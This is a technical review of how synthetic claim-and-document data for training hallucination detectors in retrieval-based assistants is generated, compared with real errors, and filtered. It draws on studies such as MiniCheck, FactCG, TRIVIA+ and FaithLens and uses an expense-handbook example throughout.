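1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts, here the deadline and the approval rule.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the approval rule these could be "Expense reports above €500 count as major expenses" and "A department head must approve every major expense."
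3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences without stating the conclusion. The claim is grounded in this document.
4. GPT-4 writes a new document that leaves out one sentence, such as the one about what counts as a major expense. The approval rule no longer follows.
5. GPT-4 checks that the remaining material really fails to support the fact, and the program discards the document if it does not.
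6. GPT-3.5 recombines the facts into smaller claims, and the program pairs these with the documents.

The result for the handbook claim would be:

| Claim | Full document | Document with one sentence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports are due within 30 days | Grounded | Grounded |
| Reports above €500 need approval | Grounded | Hallucinated |
| Both of the above | Grounded | Hallucinated |

The same claim appears with both labels, so a detector cannot succeed by using the claim's wording alone. It has to check the document for both sentences. The check in step 5 is essential because in 53% of cases, the document that was supposed to lack the evidence still supported the claim.

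The first method uses artificial documents, so the second, document-to-claim, starts from real ones. Tang and colleagues cut news articles into three parts, then had GPT-4 summarise each part in at most 15 words and GPT-3.5 split the summaries into facts. They then removed one sentence at a time from each part and had GPT-4 judge which facts the remaining sentences still supported. GPT-4 also compared the facts with the other two parts of the article, which sometimes gave the same information in different words.

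A company could apply this method directly to its handbook. If the summary is "Expense reports are due in 30 days and need approval above €500", removing the handbook's sentence about approval would leave the deadline supported and the approval rule unsupported. This only partly resembles incomplete retrieval, because a real assistant may fill the gap with a wrong guess, whereas the synthetic claim is a correct answer whose source has been removed. The method produces contradictions only by chance, and Tang and colleagues do not treat them separately because they are rare in their test collection.

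Each method produced about 7,000 examples, the first from around 400 Wikipedia claims and the second from around 300 news articles. Three researchers checked 40 examples of each kind and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels were right for 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim examples. The margin of error for samples this small is more than ten percentage points, but a substantial share of the labels is probably wrong. Individual researchers did somewhat better, at 85% and 88%. Many of the disputed cases depended on what a reader may reasonably infer. One claim, for example, was that a couple married in a Scottish village, but the document mentioned only that they lived there after the wedding.

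Tang and colleagues also tested whether the elaborate steps were needed. They used simpler methods to make two collections of 7,000 examples each. In one, GPT-4 wrote a supporting document in a single step and then changed a detail, such as a name or number, so that the document no longer fully supported the claim. In the other, GPT-4 changed three or four words of a correct summary. They trained the same model on each collection and tested it on unseen examples from the two full methods.

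The models trained on simplified data did badly, and the one trained on altered summaries did worse than guessing on the claim-to-document examples. A model trained on either full method beat every other detector in the comparison on examples from the other method. However, the simplified data was at a disadvantage because all the test examples were synthetic and came from the full methods. The experiment shows that training on altered words does not teach a detector to recognize missing evidence. It did not test whether models trained on the simplified data would also do worse on real errors.

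### Building claims from several facts

Lei, Li and colleagues at Microsoft found in *FactCG* (2025) that the document-to-claim examples were simpler than real answers. They counted how many connected facts in the document a reader would need to verify each grounded claim. They left out hallucinated claims because the document may contain no facts that lead to them. One fact was enough for 71% of the synthetic claims but only 51% of the claims in RAGTruth's answers to questions. About 6% of the synthetic claims needed three or more facts, compared with 16% of the real ones.

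Their method lets the team choose the number. Suppose the handbook goes on to say that department heads send approved reports to Finance and that Finance pays on the 15th of the month. GPT-4o lists the relations in the text as pairs of linked items:

- reports above €500 → department head (must approve them)
- department head → Finance (sends approved reports there)
- Finance → the 15th (pays on that date)

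A program selects a chain of three or four relations, and a language model writes a claim that includes all of them: "Once a department head approves a report above €500, it goes to Finance, which pays on the 15th." The claim is grounded in the full handbook. The model then removes one relation from the handbook, such as the sentence about sending reports to Finance, and the same claim becomes a hallucinated example.

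Lei and colleagues made 2,068 examples this way from the documents in Tang and colleagues' document-to-claim data. They made another 14,646 from existing collections of questions that take several facts to answer by turning each question and its answer into a statement.

No model judges whether a claim is supported, since the label follows from the removal. Lei and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a judge's mistakes cannot enter the labels. But a document may state the same relation twice or imply it elsewhere, and the method does not check for this. The risk seems serious, since 53% of Tang and colleagues' documents still supported the claim. For part of the data, Lei and colleagues also kept only the examples that an older model misclassified, to make the set harder. This selection could increase the share of bad labels, because a correct answer on a wrongly labelled example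 would also count as a misclassification.

Simple lists of relations may also drop what follows a preposition or conjunction, as Lei and colleagues note. For example, the relation extracted from the handbook might be just "department head approves expense reports", without the €500 limit. The method would then label a claim that omits the limit as grounded, even though this is one of the errors a company most wants to catch. Claims that require inference are also difficult. A text that says a shop opens on Monday and Tuesday supports "open two days a week", but neither relation matches that claim exactly.

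The added examples brought modest gains. Lei and colleagues trained three base models with and without the examples and tested each version on human-labelled claims. Leaving the examples out lowered average balanced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points, with one run per test.

They also tested whether the detectors had learned to combine facts, by taking Wikipedia claims that depend on several sentences in a source and removing one of the necessary sentences. The version of their detector with the highest average accuracy on the human-labelled claims still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted with the full evidence. The comparable MiniCheck detector accepted 62%, although both had been trained on thousands of examples with this kind of gap.

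## How to tell whether synthetic claims resemble real errors

After generating a few thousand synthetic claims, a team can run three quick checks before training a detector on them. It can compare the types of error with those in real answers, test whether the labels can be predicted from the claims without the document, and measure how easily a model separates the hallucinated claims from the grounded ones. A set of claims can pass any one of these checks and still be poor training data.

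### Comparing the types of error

Goyal and Durrett made this comparison for news summaries in 2021. They sorted errors into four categories and divided the first three into intrinsic and extrinsic. Applied to the expenses handbook, the categories look like this:

| Category | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Names, quantities and dates | Reports above €30 need approval. | Employees send reports to the Leeds office. |
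| Events (who did what) | Employees approve their department head's reports. | Finance pays out within two weeks. |
| Descriptions attached to a noun | Employees must file department reports within 30 days. | Employees must file signed expense reports within 30 days. |
| Other, such as repeated or ungrammatical text | Not divided | Not divided |

Researchers sorted by type the errors in 100 summaries of BBC articles by BART, an older language model, and in 50 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by ten models. They then did the same for errors created on purpose with a word-swapping program and a paraphrasing model.

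The synthetic errors were not of the same types, in the same proportions, as the real ones. Of BART's errors on the BBC articles, 60% were extrinsic. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, most errors were intrinsic and usually arose when a model shortened or merged sentences. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. Almost all the errors about events that the word-swapping program produced were changed pronouns. The two news collections also differed so much that synthetic errors modelled on one would probably not have suited the other.

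Those summarisation models are long out of date, but a team can still use the method, and it can express the result as a single number. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each type:

d = ½ × Σ |synthetic share − real share|

It is the fraction of synthetic errors that would have to change type for the two mixes to match, so it is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no type in common.

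Take a synthetic set that is half intrinsic and half extrinsic, like the hallucinated claims of Bergeron and colleagues. The character counts in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* put 7.5% of the hallucinated text in RAGTruth's answers to questions in conflicts and 92.5% in baseless information. The distance is

d = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.075| + |0.50 − 0.925|) = 0.425,

so more than two in five of the synthetic errors would have to change from contradictions to additions. A set made only of contradictions, which is roughly what word swapping produces, would be 0.925 away.

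The result depends heavily on which real errors the team uses and how it counts them. For the same half-and-half set:

| Real errors | What is counted | Share that are contradictions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | Characters | 7.5% | 0.43 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | Characters | 34% | 0.16 |
| RAGTruth, restaurant descriptions | Tokens | 50% | About 0 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B on several tasks | Answers with any error of that kind | 42% | 0.08 |
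| The same answers | Answers with at least 10% of that kind | 29% | 0.21 |
| Korean finance chatbot | Confirmed hallucinations | 23% | 0.27 |

The two Llama rows use counts from *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), and an answer with both kinds of error counts once for each. A synthetic set split evenly between the two kinds therefore appears to match the error mix almost perfectly for restaurant descriptions but poorly for question answering. Contradictions are also rare in the human-labelled claims on which Tang and colleagues tested MiniCheck. Cho and colleagues balanced their synthetic errors across types, and they acknowledge that the mix in their field test was different. They describe their set as a controlled stress test and do not present it as a copy of any one deployment.

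A little evidence suggests that the distance predicts how useful a training set will be. Zhang and colleagues sorted a chatbot's errors and three synthetic collections by pattern. If patterns outside the three main groups count as one category, the distance from the chatbot's errors is 0.27 for the rewritten answers, 0.39 for HaluEval and 0.65 for FADE. The closer a collection was to the chatbot's errors, the better the detector trained on it performed. But this comparison covers only three collections, which differ in many ways besides their mix of errors.

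The comparison also requires real errors, which are scarce. Suppose a company finds 50 errors and 12 of them (24%) are contradictions. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the distance from a synthetic set in which half the errors are contradictions could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.38. At the 1.5% error rate of the GPT-5 legal system, finding 50 errors would mean checking about 3,300 claims. People also overlook errors. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, RAGTruth's annotators left many hallucinated spans unlabelled, so a distance based on the original labels omits them.

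Synthetic claims and real errors can have the same mix of types and still differ in other ways. "Finance pays out within two weeks" and "Finance pays out in gold coins" are both extrinsic, but no current assistant would write the second. More categories would help, but each would contain fewer real errors to compare against.

A distance of zero is not always the right target. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection* learned from RAGTruth's natural mix and missed most of the conflicts in answers to questions. A company that cares most about wrong deadlines might want more contradictions in its training data than its assistant produces. But more examples may not be enough. In summaries, where conflicts make up a third of the hallucinated text, the same detector found only about 17% of it.

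### Testing for clues in the claim alone

If model-written false claims often contain words such as "never" and grounded claims seldom do, a detector can score well without using the document. A team can test for this by training a small classifier on the claims and their labels, without the documents. In principle, the classifier should do no better than chance, because whether a claim such as "Reports are due within 30 days" is grounded or hallucinated depends on the handbook, which the classifier has not seen.

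*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) found that classifiers can label model-written sentences far better than chance without seeing the text the sentences are about. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. These labels correspond closely to grounded, intrinsic and extrinsic. Crowd workers had earlier written sentences of each kind about image captions. The researchers gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions, then trained classifiers on the new sentences without the captions. The classifiers chose the right label for 86% to 96% of the models' sentences, compared with 72% of the crowd workers' and about a third for guessing.

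GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by writing that the people were in a swimming pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its sentences, and 92% of the sentences containing "swimming" were contradictions. A classifier that used only the ten most informative words in each model's data was right more than 60% of the time.

The researchers agreed with 94% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, so wrong labels did not cause the problem. A team can therefore check every label by hand and still have a dataset full of clues. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did well on other models' sentences, so generating claims with several models may not remove the clues. The researchers deliberately did not filter the models' output, and filtering might have removed some of the repetition.

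HaluEval's wrong answers, which ChatGPT wrote on request, have a similar weakness. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on HaluEval's documents, questions and answers, and then removed the documents from the test examples:

| HaluEval task | F1 with the document | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
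| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Without the documents, the classifier's overall F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.82. On summaries, it did little better than a detector that flagged everything, which would have an F1 of 0.67 because half of HaluEval's examples are hallucinated. On question answering, it did almost as well as it had with the documents. Chundru and Biswas conclude from the overall fall that their classifier compares answers with sources. That may be true of summaries, but their figures give little support for it in question answering, the task closest to a company assistant's.

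The classifier still had the question, and some wrong answers may be implausible to anyone who knows the subject. But it had been trained with the documents, and a classifier trained without them might have found more clues because it would have had to rely on them from the start.

Length is one such clue. HaluEval's instructions limited how much longer a wrong answer could be, but *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) still reports a link between answer length and hallucination in HaluEval.

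*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a higher figure for HaluEval, but uses a different measure, AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated example a higher score than a randomly chosen grounded one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, and neither the base rate nor the alarm threshold affects these values. Hussain and Kantarcioglu turned each answer into a list of word weights, with rarer words counting for more, and measured how similar the wrong answer's list was to the reference answer's. This comparison of words alone reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 to 0.89 on three other collections.

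The comparison requires the reference answer, which a company does not have when an employee asks a new question. It is also nearly trivial when the right answer is itself the reference, because that answer matches exactly and any difference in wording marks the other one as wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed the comparison as a control for detectors that read a language model's internal activity. In the tests they criticise, the prompt contains both the right answer and the wrong one, so a detector can pick up the difference in wording and appear to measure the model's uncertainty. The 0.98 applies to that set-up. A detector that reads one document and one claim is not given both answers together, so the figure does not show how well it could do from wording alone.

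In another experiment, their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the language model wrote its own answers to the same questions. The prewritten errors were clearly much easier for DRIFT to detect, but it reads internal activity too, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other detectors.

But chance is too strict a standard for synthetic claims, because real errors have surface clues too. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length alone separated a Llama model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 on three question sets. Niu and colleagues found that longer answers in RAGTruth tended to contain more hallucinations. A fairer test is to run the same kind of classifier on labelled claims from the company's own assistant. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.65 on those and 0.95 on the synthetic claims, the synthetic set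 contains clues that will be missing when the detector is in use.

The risk is higher when each text has only one claim, as in Bergeron and colleagues' set, and lower with methods that remove evidence, because they pair the same claim with both labels. Still, in the handbook example built with MiniCheck's method, the claim about the deadline was grounded in both documents, while the longer claim that added the approval rule was grounded in only one. A classifier could learn from such examples that longer claims are more likely to be ungrounded. Deleting a sentence can also leave an awkward gap in the document, so it is worth also running the test with the documents alone.

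A set of claims can pass this test and still be unrealistic. If a program changes "30 days" to "60 days" in some claims and "60 days" to "30 days" in others, nobody without the handbook can tell which claims are wrong. The classifier would score at chance, but the set would contain no invented payment dates, missing conditions or other common errors.

### Measuring how easily the labels separate

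In the last check, which includes the document, a team can pass its examples through an existing language model, which turns each one into a list of numbers, and plot them to see whether the hallucinated examples separate from the grounded ones. When Chen and colleagues did this for three datasets, HaluEval's hallucinations formed a separate group, while those in RAGTruth and in their own dataset, TRIVIA+, were mixed in with the grounded answers. Judging a plot by eye is subjective, so they also trained and tested detectors on each dataset.

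TRIVIA+ was designed to be harder and more realistic than earlier collections. It has 3,224 answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model left unnamed for legal reasons. The questions and documents come from five existing collections, which cover trivia, web searches, medical papers and passages that require some reasoning. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000.

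Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An answer counted as hallucinated if any of its sentences was contradicted or not mentioned. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, and more joined if the two disagreed. The researchers then dropped the least reliable annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, well above the accuracy of a single annotator.

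Selecting questions by low word overlap with the reference answer could have filled the dataset with obvious errors. To check this, the researchers grouped the answers by word overlap and found that the detectors' AUROC varied by at most 0.05 between groups.

The table compares a Mistral 7B detector, fine-tuned separately on each dataset, with an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received only a prompt. The balanced accuracies and hallucinated shares are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

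| | HaluEval (questions) | RAGTruth (questions) | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Synthetic | Natural | Natural, from selected questions |
| Hallucinated share of test answers | 50% | 18% | 35% |
| Average document length, in characters | 344 | 1,300 | 9,300 |
| Fine-tuned detector, F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned detector, balanced accuracy | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |
| LLM judge, F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
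| LLM judge, balanced accuracy | 82% | 83% | 77% |

Part of the gap between 0.996 and 0.67 comes from the base rate. If half of RAGTruth's test answers had been hallucinated, as in HaluEval, the same detector's F1 would have been about 0.78, so the base rate accounts for roughly a third of the gap. For TRIVIA+, the same correction gives about 0.75 and accounts for a quarter.

Document length also matters, but it cannot explain most of the remaining gap. On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.73 for documents under 1,000 characters and 0.50 for those over 5,000. HaluEval's documents are nearly all short, but even the detector's score on short TRIVIA+ documents is far below the 0.996 on HaluEval.

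The answers also differ in length. HaluEval has short factual answers, whereas RAGTruth's answers to questions average about 119 words, and a whole answer is labeled hallucinated if any detail in it is wrong. Human labels are also sometimes wrong, which lowers the score of even a perfect detector.

The LLM judge is a useful control because nobody fine-tuned it on any of the three datasets. Its F1 was much higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, but its balanced accuracy was about the same, so HaluEval's errors were no easier for it to find. They were easy only for the detector fine-tuned on other HaluEval examples. Since Chundru and Biswas's classifier barely needed the documents, the fine-tuned detector most likely learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes wrong answers. It may also have learned HaluEval's definition of an error, which includes answers that are just too vague. A team can check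 its own data for the same pattern. If a fine-tuned detector is nearly perfect and a good LLM judge is not, the training set probably contains clues or labelling habits that real answers will not share.

None of this shows that a detector trained on HaluEval would fail on real errors. Chen and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same dataset, and left testing across datasets to future work. The detector may have learned to compare answers with documents as well as to spot ChatGPT's style. Spotting that style wouldn't help with real answers, but comparing them with documents might.

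Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested DRIFT across datasets. After training on HaluEval, it scored 0.51 on RAGTruth, which is no better than guessing. But it scored only 0.44 when they trained it on RAGTruth itself, so the synthetic training data can't explain the failure.

A low separability score doesn't prove that synthetic errors are realistic either, because wrong labels can also lower it. If a fifth of the labels in a synthetic set were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would agree with only 80% of them, and the set would look about as hard as RAGTruth. A team needs to check a sample of the labels by hand before treating a low score as evidence of realism.

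## What filtering and curation can and cannot repair

Builders rarely train a detector on everything a model generates. They filter the examples first, and a filter can act on four different properties. For claims generated from the expenses handbook, the four might look like this:

| Property | Example a filter should reject | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Document quality | A page of cookie notices mixed in with the handbook | Fixed rules on length, punctuation and repetition |
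| Label correctness | "A €600 report needs approval", labelled hallucinated although the handbook implies it | A second model labels the claim, and the team drops disagreements |
| Difficulty and diversity | The fortieth claim that changes "30 days" to another number | A score from an existing detector, or a search for similar examples |
| Realism | "Finance pays out in gold coins" | Comparison with errors from a working assistant |

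An example can pass a check for one property and fail a check for another, so one filter cannot replace the others. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) inserted known faults into synthetic training data and found that a filter for hallucinations and a filter for general quality rejected largely different examples. Published pipelines usually check document quality and labels, and some check difficulty. Few check realism, because that requires a collection of real errors.

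### Cleaning the documents

Bergeron and colleagues give a count for each step of their pipeline:

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Take a random sample of English web pages | – | 250,000 |
| Apply cleaning rules | 163,976 | 86,024 |
| Rewrite each page in one of 18 styles and generate one claim from it | 0 | 86,024 |
| Require a larger model to agree with the label | 3,004 | 83,020 |
| Require two further models to prefer the same response | 7,660 | 75,360 |

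The cleaning rules remove far more than the later steps combined. They follow the rules used to build C4, an older collection of web text. They reject pages with fewer than five sentences or 50 words, lines without end punctuation, placeholder text, cookie notices and words on a blocklist. They also remove near-duplicates of passages in pages already kept.

On a web page, a line without a full stop is often part of a menu or an advertisement, but in a company document it may be a table row, a form field or a bullet point, such as "Meals abroad: €60 per day". The rules may therefore remove the formats that companies use most, though Bergeron and colleagues did not apply them to company files. The handbook passage has only two sentences and 21 words, so it would fail both length rules if it stood alone, as a chat message or a short policy notice often does.

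Rewriting restores some variety, but only in running text, because none of the 18 styles is a table, form or spreadsheet. A detector's training data would therefore contain few examples of empty fields, which are a common source of errors in RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions.

Other cleaning rules carry a similar risk. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes paragraphs with high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts their wording poorly. Price lists and product codes are also hard to predict, so this rule could remove them. A company that generates claims from its own documents can read a sample of what its rules reject before relying on those rules.

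### Checking the labels

Bergeron and colleagues checked the labels by having Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, classify each claim again using the document. They discarded examples where the new label differed from the original, which removed only 3.5% of them.

The last step in the table instead checks the pairs of responses used to train the detector. Each pair has one response to imitate, written by Qwen3-32B, and one to avoid, written by a model about a fiftieth of its size. Both responses contain a verdict and a justification. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 each pick the better response without being told which model wrote which, and the pair stays in the training data only if both pick Qwen3-32B's. Llama 3.3 is not a fully independent judge, because it also rewrote the documents and wrote the claims.

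This consensus step raised the detector's average balanced accuracy on human-labelled claims from 75.3% to 75.7%. Bergeron and colleagues call the gain modest but crucial, because without it their detector would fall just behind a general model with 72 billion parameters. The 0.4-point gain could also come from chance variation between training runs. The team did not test the pipeline without the cleaning rules, the rewriting or the label check, so how much those steps contribute is unknown.

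Two experts compared the responses for 100 examples. They agreed on 75, and in 71 of those they preferred the larger model's response. This supports the choice of which response to imitate, but it is not evidence about whether the claims resemble real errors.

The low rejection rate may be a warning, because the synthetic claims seem to have been easier for the model than real ones. Qwen3-32B agreed with 96.5% of the synthetic labels, but its balanced accuracy on the human-labelled claims averaged 77.6%. The two figures are roughly comparable because half of the synthetic claims are grounded. Faults in the human labels account for some of the 19-point gap, possibly a good part of it, but probably not all. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of the benchmarks it uses, including this one, which found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

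### What a label check throws away

A checker is more likely to make a mistake on a subtle claim than on a plain one, so a label check changes the mix of errors. Suppose a team generates 1,000 false claims from its handbook. Most are plain, such as "Employees have a full year to file". One in ten is subtle, such as "Your department head must approve the report", which leaves out the €500 limit. The figures are invented:

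| | Generated | Checker agrees that the claim is false | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 98% | 882 |
| Subtle | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 942 |

The share of subtle claims falls from 10% to 60 / 942, or 6.4%. In general, if *s* is the share of subtle claims before the check, and the checker agrees on a fraction *a* of the subtle claims and *b* of the plain ones, the share afterwards is

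s′ = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

A second checker with the same rates would lower the share to 4.0% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Generating more claims would not help, because the same check would still leave the share at 6.4% with 10,000 claims.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, describe a similar limit mathematically. They study models that generate data, filter it with an imperfect checker and retrain on what is left. In their simplest case, a linear regression, the expected squared error after one round has two parts:

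error = variance from random generation + error that depends on the checker and the starting model.

The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of synthetic examples, but the rest of the error does not. Over many rounds, the model moves towards what the checker accepts as true, which the paper calls its "knowledge center". Filtering still helped an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits, which improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining and deteriorated without the filter. This is only an analogy for detectors, because they are not generative models and most teams filter their training data once.

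The check removes some subtle claims, but it also keeps many wrong labels out of the training set. Suppose the generator also wrote 150 claims that it labelled hallucinated although the handbook supports them. Without the check, 150 of 1,150 labels (13%) would be wrong. If the checker catches 90% of these, 15 wrong labels remain among 957 examples (1.6%). The team has then removed 135 wrong labels and lost 58 correct ones, 40 of them for subtle claims. Most teams should probably accept that loss. Some generation methods, such as MiniCheck's claim-to-document method, produce too many wrong labels to be usable without a check.

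A disagreement over a label looks the same whether the label is wrong or the example is hard. Liu and colleagues create errors by replacing an exact figure with a vague one, so that "3,900 people" becomes "nearly 4,000 people". They then have several models, including GPT-4.1 and the MiniCheck detector, judge the labels together. Models that accept ordinary rounding would reject these examples, and a team with strict standards would lose examples it wanted to keep. People also disagree about such cases. When Chen and colleagues had three people judge the same answer, their agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

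A team can have people read the rejected claims instead of discarding them. In the example, reading the 193 rejects would recover all 40 lost subtle claims, while finding the same 40 in the unfiltered set would mean reading up to 1,150 claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues automate a related idea with a pipeline that diagnoses why an example failed and generates a replacement. This recovered more examples than trying again. But if the replacement has to pass the same checker, subtle claims are still at a disadvantage.

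Si and colleagues checked the labels of 35,554 examples that Lei and colleagues had also used, including MiniCheck's synthetic data and part of an older collection of sentence pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, wrote a verdict and an explanation for each example, and the filter removed the 14,258 (40%) whose existing label disagreed with the verdict. The hand check of MiniCheck's data had found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong, so unless the older collection's labels are much worse, the filter also removed many correctly labelled examples. Si and colleagues warn that the filter "can retain too many easy samples".

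The closest thing to a direct test comes from Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*. They trained small detectors on false answers from HaluEval and from MedHallu, a collection of synthetic medical errors. MiniCheck gave each false answer a probability that the source supported it, so a high score marks a subtle error. They then dropped the answers at one end of the scale or both:

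| False answers used for training | Average F1, 3-billion-parameter detector |
|---|---|
| All | 0.743 |
| Without the plainest (below 0.25) | 0.756 |
| Without the subtlest (above 0.75) | 0.714 |
| Without either | 0.712 |

Removing the answers that MiniCheck mistook for supported, which is roughly what a label check does, lowered the score. Two things weaken this evidence. First, the test errors are synthetic and come from the same collections as the training data, so any labelling mistakes in the training data probably recur in the test data, and training on them would raise the score. Second, the results for a smaller, 1-billion-parameter detector are erratic. Its F1 fell from 0.614 to 0.499 without the subtlest answers but rose to 0.625 when the least subtle were removed as well, and its accuracy was close to guessing in most versions.

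### Selecting for difficulty and variety

Losing subtle claims matters because training on hard examples seems to prepare a detector for easy ones better than the reverse. Xie and colleagues compared errors written with and without their descriptions of specific patterns, which made the errors harder to catch. The figures below are averages over their three collections of conversations:

| | F1 on harder errors | F1 on easier errors |
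|---|---|---|
| Trained on harder errors | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Trained on easier errors | 0.86 | 0.99 |

In a comparison using only synthetic errors, training on the harder ones lowered the score on the easier test by less than 0.02, while training on the easier ones lowered the score on the harder test by about 0.08.

The hardest examples may not be worth much extra effort. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tests how the difficulty of training examples affects a related task, filling gaps in program code without inventing things. The researchers drew 5,000 false completions from each of three difficulty bands and matched them by error type and programming language. Models trained on easy examples filled the gap exactly right 32.7% of the time, compared with 37.4% for medium examples and 37.7% for hard ones, so nearly all the gain came from moving from easy to medium examples.

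A team can also keep every example and change the training order. Pandit and colleagues' larger detector reached an average F1 of 0.66 with examples in random order and 0.76 with examples ordered from obvious to subtle. That gain is bigger than the effect of any of their cut-offs. However, the ordering depends on MiniCheck's scores, and Pandit and colleagues caution that training may pass MiniCheck's biases on to the detector.

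Difficulty scores do not prevent repetition. A thousand subtle claims that all change a deadline would teach a detector little about approvals. Si and colleagues therefore added two filters after their label check:

1. The explanation filter keeps an example only if the explanation makes the model they are training more confident in the correct label. It removed 4,363 examples.
2. The diversity filter groups similar examples into ten clusters and takes the most central one from each as a probe. A candidate stays only if placing it in the prompt makes the model more confident on at least five of the ten probes. It removed 5,004 examples and left 11,929, a third of the original number.

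They tested each filter by leaving it out. The scores are F1 averaged over the two labels, in percent, on 12 human-labelled collections that include real model errors. The spread is the standard deviation across the collections:

| Filters used | Average | Spread | RAGTruth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4 | 4.6 | 86.8 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 | 84.5 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 | 85.5 |
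| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| None | 81.2 | 6.7 | 82.7 |

The detector improved by 5.2 points with a third as many examples in its first stage of training, which is much stronger evidence for filtering than the 0.4 points that Bergeron and colleagues found. All versions were then trained in a second stage on another 16,714 examples from Lei and colleagues. Si and colleagues did not filter these because they regarded them as already verified and of high quality.

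The label filter contributed most, despite removing so many examples. Some of its benefit may be specific to detectors that learn from explanations. When DeepSeek's verdict contradicts the label, its explanation supports the wrong answer, so a detector trained on both learns from conflicting information. A detector trained only on labels would avoid this conflict and might gain less from the filter.

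The diversity filter raised the average score and made the scores more even, but with it the detector scored 4.5 points lower on RAGTruth, the collection closest to a company assistant's work. On summaries of media interviews, it scored 8.7 points higher with the filter. Some of these differences may be chance, because each comes from one collection. Still, the filter favours examples that help across many kinds of text, and a company with a single assistant may not need that breadth. The probes also come from the training data, so the filter measures variety among synthetic and older examples, not how well they cover the assistant's errors.

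### Selecting for realism

None of the filters described so far compares a synthetic claim with a real error. This follows from their design, and the studies did not test it. For example, the pipeline built by Bergeron and colleagues could pass a clean document with a correctly labelled claim and a well-argued justification, even if no assistant would ever make the error in that claim. Bergeron and colleagues acknowledge that, despite several filters, their claims may not capture the nuances of hallucinations in real use.

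Choosing the most difficult synthetic errors is a poor way to get realistic ones. Pandit and colleagues collected a language model's own wrong answers to the MedHallu questions and scored them with MiniCheck alongside the errors written on purpose. The model's own mistakes averaged 0.25 to 0.28, depending on the difficulty tier, and the written errors 0.30 to 0.39. A difficulty filter that kept the highest scores would therefore favour the written errors. Training on the written errors also gave a better F1 on MedHallu, 0.73 against 0.69 for training on the model's own, but the MedHallu test consists of written errors too, which favoured the detector trained on them.

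Synthetic errors can also be similar to correct answers without being realistic. Xie and colleagues measured the distance between their synthetic errors and correct answers and treated a smaller distance as a sign of quality. A small distance makes it harder for a detector to rely on style. But changing one number in a correct answer also produces a small distance, and changed facts were much rarer than unsupported additions in RAGTruth's answers to questions.

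A realism filter needs real examples, although perhaps not many. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, used 200 to 400 of them to adjust the influence of several thousand synthetic ones. They worked on text classification, such as labelling financial phrases, and not on hallucination detection. Instead of discarding examples, they gave each text *x* with label *y* a weight:

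weight = P′(y | x) / Q(y | x)

P′ is the probability that a classifier trained on the small real set assigns to the label, and Q is the probability assigned by one trained on the synthetic set. If P′ is 0.8 and Q is 0.4, the example counts double. If P′ is 0.1 and Q is 0.9, it counts for about a ninth. The weights thus favour examples whose labels fit the real data and are not already obvious from the synthetic data.

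On the financial phrases, the results were:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, unweighted | 77.4% |
| Small real set alone | 78.1% |
| Synthetic, weighted | 82.1% |
| Synthetic, with weights updated during training | 82.7% |
| Full real training set | 84.7% |

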